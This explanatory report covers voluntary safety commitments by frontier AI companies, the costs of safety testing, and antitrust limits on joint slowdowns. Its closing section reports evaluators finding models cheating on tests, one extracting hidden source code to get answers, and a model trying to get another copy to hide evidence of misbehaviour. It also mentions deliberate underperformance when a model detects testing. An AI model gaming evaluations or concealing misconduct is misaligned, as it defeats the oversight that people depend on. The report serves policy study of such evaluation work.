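# Industry self-regulation in frontier AI: what outside testing, safety reports and internal rules cost, and whether they change what companies do

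## What AI companies have promised to do about safety

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are usually counted among them. The dangers that appear most often in their safety documents are models that could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or do expert-level AI research and so speed up AI development.

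Since 2023 these companies have made a series of public promises about how they will handle such dangers. Most of this is self-regulation, meaning safety practices that companies adopt, define and enforce themselves, without a legal duty. California and the European Union have since put some of these practices into law. Keeping the promises takes time and money and can mean holding back a finished product, so it matters whether they change what companies train and release or mostly describe what companies were going to do anyway.

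### Outside testing, safety reports and safety frameworks

Outside testing means safety tests of a model by people who do not work for its developer, such as staff at a government institute, a non-profit or a contractor. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models so that its staff could assess the risks. Much of this work is "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully.

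Developers usually publish safety reports as system cards, which accompany new models and describe their test results and safeguards (measures that lower risk, such as misuse filters or limits on who gets access). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cites a typical finding by OpenAI, that o1-preview and o1-mini had reached the company's "medium" risk level because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats.

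A safety framework is a developer's own written rules about which model capabilities require which safeguards. The rules centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protection. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready.

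In principle, the company names a dangerous ability in its framework, testers look for it, the company reports the result in the system card, and the framework then determines what the company must do. Only the last step affects the product, so a company can complete the earlier steps thoroughly and still release the same model on the same day.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to

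1. red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
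7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outside testing and published safety reports come directly from this list, but its last item is close to what an AI company would call its ordinary business.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Where the July 2023 text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. Under the earlier wording, a company whose models were less powerful than GPT-4 could have signed without having any model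 to test.

The commitments had two important gaps. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien, writing at the time for GovAI, a research organisation, pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explicitly set out how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release. A company could therefore find a serious problem, publish it and launch anyway without breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues note the second gap, which is that nobody set up a mechanism to check what the companies did or to tell the public about it. When they later scored the sixteen companies, the results were very uneven. The wording was also loose. A year on, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that even a reward scheme that excluded many problems with models arguably complied.

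### The first frameworks and the Seoul summit

Safety frameworks began separately, as an idea METR put forward in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November, a British minister wrote to seven frontier companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. OpenAI adopted its own framework before the end of the year.

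Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Ten were American or Canadian: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

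These commitments went further than the White House ones on the point Ee and O'Brien had raised. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company would keep risk below them, and state in advance what the company would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring the risk down. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

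Four more companies joined afterwards, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's tracking page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six of the other eight signatories as having no framework (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

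The twelve documents differ a good deal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. More recent versions are fuller. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits five leading developers with new or expanded frameworks, but finds that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

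### Why governments settled for promises

The British government gave the longest explanation of its reasoning. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He said the only people then testing the safety of AI were the organisations building it, and even they did not always know what their models might become capable of. He said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", and he announced a government AI Safety Institute that would learn to do the testing.

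In February 2024, UK ministers added a concern about timing in their policy paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They warned that binding rules introduced too soon could miss the real risks, stifle innovation or "quickly become out of date". Voluntary measures would let the state "test and learn" first. In Washington, the case had more to do with speed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the pledges as "an important bridge to government action" because companies could start on them at once while an executive order and legislation were on the way. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

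In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and the risks it poses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands", meaning that it allowed the government to monitor risks but gave it no power to prevent them.

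The argument that companies know their systems best was a fair one in 2023, at least for the most extreme risks, where governments had hardly any testing capacity. But if companies know the systems best, they are also best placed to choose what to promise and how to measure it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, argues that developers design the commitments, define the risks and select the criteria, and answer to no forum for their safety decisions. Companies can also update ageing rules faster than a legislature could, but they don't need a legislature's agreement to change them. Anthropic's framework went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026, by the count in METR's *Published company policies*.

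In a 2024 paper, British ministers conceded that competition might give companies commercial incentives that conflict with the public good, and predicted that every country will eventually want some binding rules.

### What counts as a changed decision

A decision about training, release or safeguards counts as changed if it would probably have been different without the practice in question. The definition includes "probably" because no one can observe, for example, what companies would have done in 2024 without the Seoul summit. A promise, test or report can lead to four outcomes, each of which could also have other causes.

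| Outcome | What the company does | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| More paperwork only | Runs a test or publishes a document, then releases the model as planned | Customers and researchers want documentation anyway |
| A new safeguard | Adds a misuse filter or protects the model's weights better | Fear of lawsuits or bad press; the weights are valuable property |
| Different release terms | Restricts the model to selected customers, or withholds a feature or the weights | Too little computing capacity; a wish to keep the technology from rivals |
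| A changed training or release date | Postpones or stops a training run or a launch | Engineering trouble, late chips, the marketing calendar |

The paperwork row does not count as a changed decision, although a report may help someone outside the company to act. The other rows are ordered roughly from least to most expensive for the developer, not by how much they improve safety. A good filter may well prevent more harm than a three-week delay.

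Scholars of treaties have long faced the same need to ask what would have happened otherwise. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often comply with treaties because they wrote them to require little. They agreed with other scholars that states mostly comply with international agreements, even where enforcement is weak, but disputed the inference that enforcement hardly matters. They considered depth a better measure, meaning how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would have done without it.

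AI companies may also have promised things they were already doing. In *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary of the White House commitments for clients, the law firm WilmerHale noted that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. Those companies could keep that promise without changing anything. Similarly, OpenAI promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but its statement in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, mentions one it had adopted the year before, so the promise required little of it. Amazon and Microsoft are better evidence that the summit had an effect, because they published their frameworks only afterwards, when they faced a deadline. But publication alone doesn't show whether the frameworks later changed a release.

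Selection is also a problem, because the companies that sign first may be the ones with the least to change. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven White House signatories scored higher because their business practices already suited the commitments.

A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful. A company that tests willingly in a quiet year may want to stop when a rival is about to launch, and a public promise can make stopping embarrassing. The effect would appear only later, when the company kept testing under pressure, and it would be easy to miss. A promise can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it. A developer that commits to ten safeguards and builds six has failed to keep its word, but it might have built none without the commitment.

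A company's own statement that safety concerns led it to delay a model is weak evidence by itself, because it makes the company look good. The evidence is stronger if a written rule specified the consequence before the test result came in, if internal records from the time show staff arguing over that rule, or if a competitor with a similar model and no such rule went ahead with its release.

Vague rules make it much harder to tell whether a framework changed a decision, because that depends on knowing what the framework required. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' documents and found the commitments too imprecise to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Wang and her colleagues propose a modest remedy. Six months after making a pledge, a company would publish a list of what it had done under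 each commitment and state what it would not have done without the pledge.

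## What the safety measures cost and why companies say the cost matters

A company under pressure is most likely to drop the safety practices that cost it the most, so a practice's cost helps predict whether that practice will ever change a decision. Developers often describe safety work as expensive but publish few figures. Those figures cover fees and computing, but delay probably costs more.

### Five kinds of cost

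The most visible cost is money for staff, computing and outside evaluators. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in the prospectus for its 2026 public share sale, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive specialists and safety. The company did not disclose what it spends on safety research, but it said separately that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. A single week is weak evidence of a full year's use, and the percentage does not include staff.

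Evaluators' fees have recently become a large expense. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, about 0.6% of its $35 billion revenue for the twelve months to September 2026. The revenue figure is from the company's prospectus, as cited by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Sometimes the developer pays nothing. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes talks about METR doing part of the work at Anthropic with its own funds.

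The cost of delaying a release is harder to estimate. Anthropic told investors that new models increase customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It also has to keep paying for computing during a delay. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

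No developer appears to have published an estimate of the revenue it lost by holding a model back for safety reasons. Total revenue is only a rough guide to the size of that loss. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $1.3 billion a week, but a company keeps selling its existing models during a delay and loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought.

Outside scrutiny can also expose a company's secrets. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, and the company concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions data theft by insiders with access to Anthropic's systems among the threats the company describes to investors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the early 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework,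 has written in a personal capacity that an outside reviewer can publicly criticise the company based on private information, and that the company can hardly reply without revealing more of it.

Safety testing can also increase a company's legal risk. Anthropic warns investors that people may sue over harm its models cause, and a test report showing that the company knew of a danger before release would help anyone who sued. There is no public figure for how much any developer has lost through leaked secrets or legal claims because of its safety work.

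Safeguards can also make the product worse. A filter meant to stop people from getting help with a dangerous pathogen will sometimes refuse a vaccine researcher. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic staff handle complaints from customers whom the filters wrongly block, rule on requests for exemptions, and check that partners selling the models on other platforms run the same filters. The filters also use computing power. No developer appears to have published an estimate of the sales it loses by wrongly refusing requests.

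The least visible burden of a company's safety rules is on its employees' attention, since the people who carry out the rules would often otherwise be doing other safety work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's drive to protect its model weights led it to neglect duller security improvements that would have helped against many more kinds of attack. He gives no figure for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But it should matter even to someone who cares nothing for Anthropic's profits, because it reduces safety.

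Karnofsky concludes that companies should aim for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. He worries that when a rule is very burdensome and achieves little, staff start following its letter rather than its spirit, and people inside and outside the company turn against safety rules in general.

Suppose a filter removes 10 units of risk for 2 units of pain, and a long pause removes 30 units of risk for 60 of pain. The filter removes 5 units of risk per unit of pain and the pause removes half a unit, so the company should start with the filter. This is a sensible way to rank measures, but it doesn't show how many are enough. A company could adopt every low-pain measure available and still have a model too dangerous to release. The method also relies on the company's own estimate of its pain, which outsiders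 can't check while so few of the figures are public.

### The argument from competitive disadvantage

Anthropic could easily afford more testing. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. When developers say that the cost of safety matters, they mostly mean the disadvantage of paying for it when their competitors don't.

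The strongest form of the argument is that safety measures can set a careful developer back and leave the world no safer, or perhaps slightly less safe. If a developer spends three months testing a model and fitting safeguards, and a less careful rival with a similar model does not, customers move to the rival. The careful developer loses revenue and can afford fewer chips and researchers, so its next model is further behind. The dangerous capability reaches the public on the same day it would have anyway, but from the company with weaker safeguards. Governments also give less weight to the careful developer's advice, because it no longer leads the field.

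METR raised this worry when it proposed safety frameworks in 2023, warning that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company relax its own rules if rivals did not follow similar ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's founding charter, in which the company expressed concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

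Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on the same reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but treated limits on the speed of progress as a matter for the whole industry, because a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that the company will not slow down on its own, and analysts told Reuters much the same about every leading developer.

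Karnofsky also argues that a company that falls behind loses some of its power to persuade others to stop, because an offer to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the leader. He thinks a lone pause today, when the evidence of danger is still ambiguous, would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and less careful and customers switch quickly, and these conditions change from year to year. A developer six months ahead of everyone else could spend six weeks on testing and still launch first, and Karnofsky allows that a few companies with a long lead might slow things down somewhat. The argument also suits the developers who make it, since each can think of itself as the careful one and cite the others as its reason for going on.

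### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how much of this depends on the companies' incentives. Companies A and B each have a new model and must choose whether to test it or ship it untested. The numbers are invented and represent how well each company does in each case, with A's number first.

| | B tests | B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A ships untested** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

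If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 9 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 2 by testing and 4 by shipping. Shipping is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both ship and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off.

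Now let a company pay a penalty of 4 whenever it ships untested.

| | B tests | B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **A ships untested** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

A now gets 6 by testing and 5 by shipping if B tests, and 2 by testing and 0 by shipping if B ships. Testing is the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both test, each gets 6, and neither incurs the penalty.

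Without a penalty, shipping is worth 3 more than testing when the rival tests and 2 more when the rival ships, so any penalty above 3 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 2.5, each company prefers to ship if the other tests and to test if the other ships, so the likely result is that one tests and the other ships. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A tests and B ships, leaving A with 2 and B with 9. A developer that complains about a law binding it but not its foreign rivals is describing roughly this position.

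Companies that release models every few months play the game repeatedly, which makes testing easier to sustain. Suppose each company tests until the other skips testing, then never tests again. A company that skips testing gets 9 once and 4 in every later round, while one that keeps testing gets 6 every round. Testing is the better choice if a company values a payoff in the next round at least 60% as much as the same payoff now. But each company has to be able to see whether the other really tested, and a company that believes the next model will settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

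Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI today. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a leader's slowdown as an opportunity rather than a warning. This is consistent with the first table, where B does best by shipping while A tests. The disagreement is over the prisoner's dilemma's assumption that each company prefers both testing to both shipping. A company in third place may not prefer that, because it would stay in third place if everyone slowed down together, and it may not believe in the danger anyway. Karnofsky gives no numbers, but lowering B's result when both test from 6 to 3 would represent this.

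| | B tests | B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 3 | 2, 9 |
| **A ships untested** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both companies still ship and get 4 each. But B now has no reason to sign an agreement to test, since that would take it from 4 to 3, and seeing A test gives B no reason to do the same. The penalty of 4 no longer works either. A would test, but B would still ship, because it would get 5 by shipping and only 3 by testing. A would then be the only one testing and would get 2. Only a penalty above 6 would make B test in every case. If Karnofsky is right about such rivals, promises between companies will achieve little, and a government would need stronger penalties than the ordinary dilemma suggests.

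It is hard to judge whether he is right, partly because he declines to name the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it. Their support suggests that at least some leading developers prefer the joint bargain, although endorsing it required no sacrifice from them.

### Is testing really such a burden?

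Some critics think the first table exaggerates the benefit of releasing a model untested. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argued that testing costs too little to slow anyone down. She was a policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy and wanted Congress to make testing compulsory. She estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. She called this a rough calculation, but even if the tests cost ten times as much, they would add only 1.2% to Gemini's training bill.

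This reply is convincing about fees, and even the Accenture programme, though vastly bigger, is small beside Anthropic's revenue. But the reply doesn't address the other costs. A $235,000 test that takes a month may be expensive because of the time rather than the fee, and a test that finds a problem leads to filters, refused requests and perhaps a postponed launch. Wilson's figures also date from 2024, before companies began planning for evaluators who stay all year.

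Another reply is that good records save money. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that documenting safety decisions can reduce a developer's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough governance records can lower liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. Using common documents and methods would also keep companies from repeating one another's work, one of the benefits Felstead expects from sharing evaluation techniques.

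Kierans and colleagues also argue that American courts can already penalise carelessness without any new AI law. In 1932 a court found a tugboat inadequately equipped because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same logic, a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals didn't test either, and a court might use a voluntary standard to measure reasonable care. In the game, this liability would act as a penalty for releasing an untested model. Its size would depend on whether victims could trace the harm to a particular model, which would be difficult after, say, a cyberattack that used several. The savings are uncertain too, because insurers and courts have had decades to learn what good records look like for nuclear operators, but not for AI developers.

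Amodei's own reply is that safety can benefit a company, through a process he calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how it works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turn down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. In the game, this amounts to a reward for testing, and a reward above 3 would have the same effect as a penalty above 3.

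Amodei offers this as his own observation, without counts or named examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that it misleads, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, and rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to influence its rivals, which pushes those rivals to go faster as well as to be safer. Amodei acknowledges that tension and says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In its prospectus, the company is more guarded, telling investors that it expects the market to reward safety but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

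Mark Zuckerberg of Meta goes further than Amodei. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That is plausible for an AI agent that deletes its owner's files, but much less so for a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, because the victims are not the customers and the customers may never notice the defect.

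So the replies are most convincing about the smaller burdens. Fees are low, keeping records may save as much money as it costs, and a good reputation probably helps with hiring. But the replies do little to address the problem of a long delay while a close rival launches. The obvious solution to that is for the companies to wait together.

### Why companies can't simply agree to share the burden

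Competition law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an output restriction, a deal between competitors to produce less. If the court decided that the deal was a "naked" restriction, with no purpose except to limit production, it would hold the deal illegal without weighing its effects, and a safety motive would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harm.

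The first table in the game shows why courts are wary. Two companies agree to hold back, and each gets 6 instead of 4. Economists use the same table to explain price-fixing cartels. A judge can't tell from the companies' gains alone whether customers got a safer product or just a slower, more expensive one.

Within days of Amodei's September essay, AI users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the case as resting on the companies' public agreement to slow down. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by the way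 they framed the plan, when they could have stressed shared safety protocols and let any slowdown follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

Much other cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanging incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to sharing cyber threat information, which American regulators said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of innovation are much riskier. Any company may decide on its own to slow work on its models. Developers can therefore share the inexpensive parts of safety work fairly freely, but they may not be allowed to split the cost of delay, which most discourages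 them from acting alone.

Cooperation on safety can also limit how much companies do. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology for cutting emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could face the same complaint if they settled on a common standard and promised not to exceed it.

Companies have lacked official guidance when they most wanted it. Anthropic asked for guidance in 2024, in a submission that Felstead quotes. Instead, according to the July 2026 essay *The "Safety" Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that December. The Trump administration opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. The agencies were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)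 asked antitrust experts what the new guidelines should cover.

Amodei has suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Regulators have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with a waiver "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for leading companies to keep out newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products and that the law already allows genuine safety collaboration.

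In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of specialists the question. Most opposed an exemption, and one said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many would still welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. The letter would tell companies how the department meant to use its own powers. It would not stop a private lawsuit like the one the subscribers have brought, although a judge might find it persuasive.

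## Outside testing before a model is released

A developer can let outsiders test a model before launch without any agreement with its rivals. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have done it too. The testers cannot stop a launch. They can only find problems, and the developer decides whether to fix them, so the value of outside testing depends largely on how often testers find something the developer's own staff would have missed.

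### How outsiders tested GPT-5

The Future of Life Institute, which surveyed AI developers about their testing, lists nine outside groups that tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the security firm Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills. METR examined whether it could automate AI research or keep itself running outside human control. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, looked for covert behaviour. Gray Swan and FAR.AI attacked the model's safeguards, and the British and American governments' testing institutes looked at cyber, biological and chemical risks. The ninth group was Microsoft, which is only loosely an outsider because it has a large investment in OpenAI.

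Outside testers sign a contract before they start work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements, which require testers to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, including the unreleased model, its outputs and anything they discover by using it. A tester who finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model therefore needs written approval to publish the finding.

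OpenAI then gave the testers early checkpoints (saved versions from before the model was finished) and later the versions it was considering for launch. Testers who get an early checkpoint have more time, but the company may change the model afterwards. A late version is closer to the product but leaves less time to act on the results.

Test results also depend on which safeguards are on. A model may fail to help with a weapon because its safeguards work or because it lacks the knowledge. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test both knowledge and safeguards. In their small study, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed similar knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, each answering 70% to 75% of test questions correctly. But GPT-4o's safeguards were far weaker. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o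 complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

Between them, GPT-5's testers had the first three kinds of access in the table below. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the deeper kinds, which they call grey-box and white-box access, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | Main risk to the developer |
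|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface, with filters on | Whether the product's safeguards hold | Little more than any customer poses |
| The same model with filters off | What the model does when only its own training holds it back | Harmful output in careless hands |
| A "helpful-only" version, without refusal training | How much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed | A thief or a dishonest tester could misuse it |
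| Grey-box: some internal measurements, or the right to train the model further | Abilities that ordinary questions fail to bring out | The tester could work out parts of the model's design |
| White-box: full view of the model's internal workings | Hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in the answers | The tester could reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights |

Several testers could also read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reading it can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose because it has detected that it is being tested.

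The longest continuous access any tester had before release was between two and three weeks, or roughly 10 to 15 working days. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The outside tests of GPT-5 ended before its public release, but by then OpenAI's own staff were already using the model widely.

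METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this revealed many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR concluded that slightly improved versions of GPT-5 were unlikely to become dangerous by automating AI research or by copying themselves beyond human control.

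METR published its full report after OpenAI had reviewed it. Testers could publish without approval only if they ran their tests on the released model. OpenAI summarised the outside findings in its own system card, asked the testers to check the facts, and had the final say over the contents. OpenAI also made the launch decision. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

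### Terms for the models of 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, the full chain of thought and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

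The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Relying on the developer's scores made the test less independent.

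OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review would only protect confidential information, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

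METR also described a problem that longer testing would not solve. OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, some of which involved the model trying to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents. But a later model that appears to misbehave less may only have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which is one argument for giving evaluators ongoing access, as Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators.

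GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company judged to have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that outside testers had very different levels of access. SecureBio received a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and could see which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt. Apollo had three days and could read the model's reasoning for only two of them.

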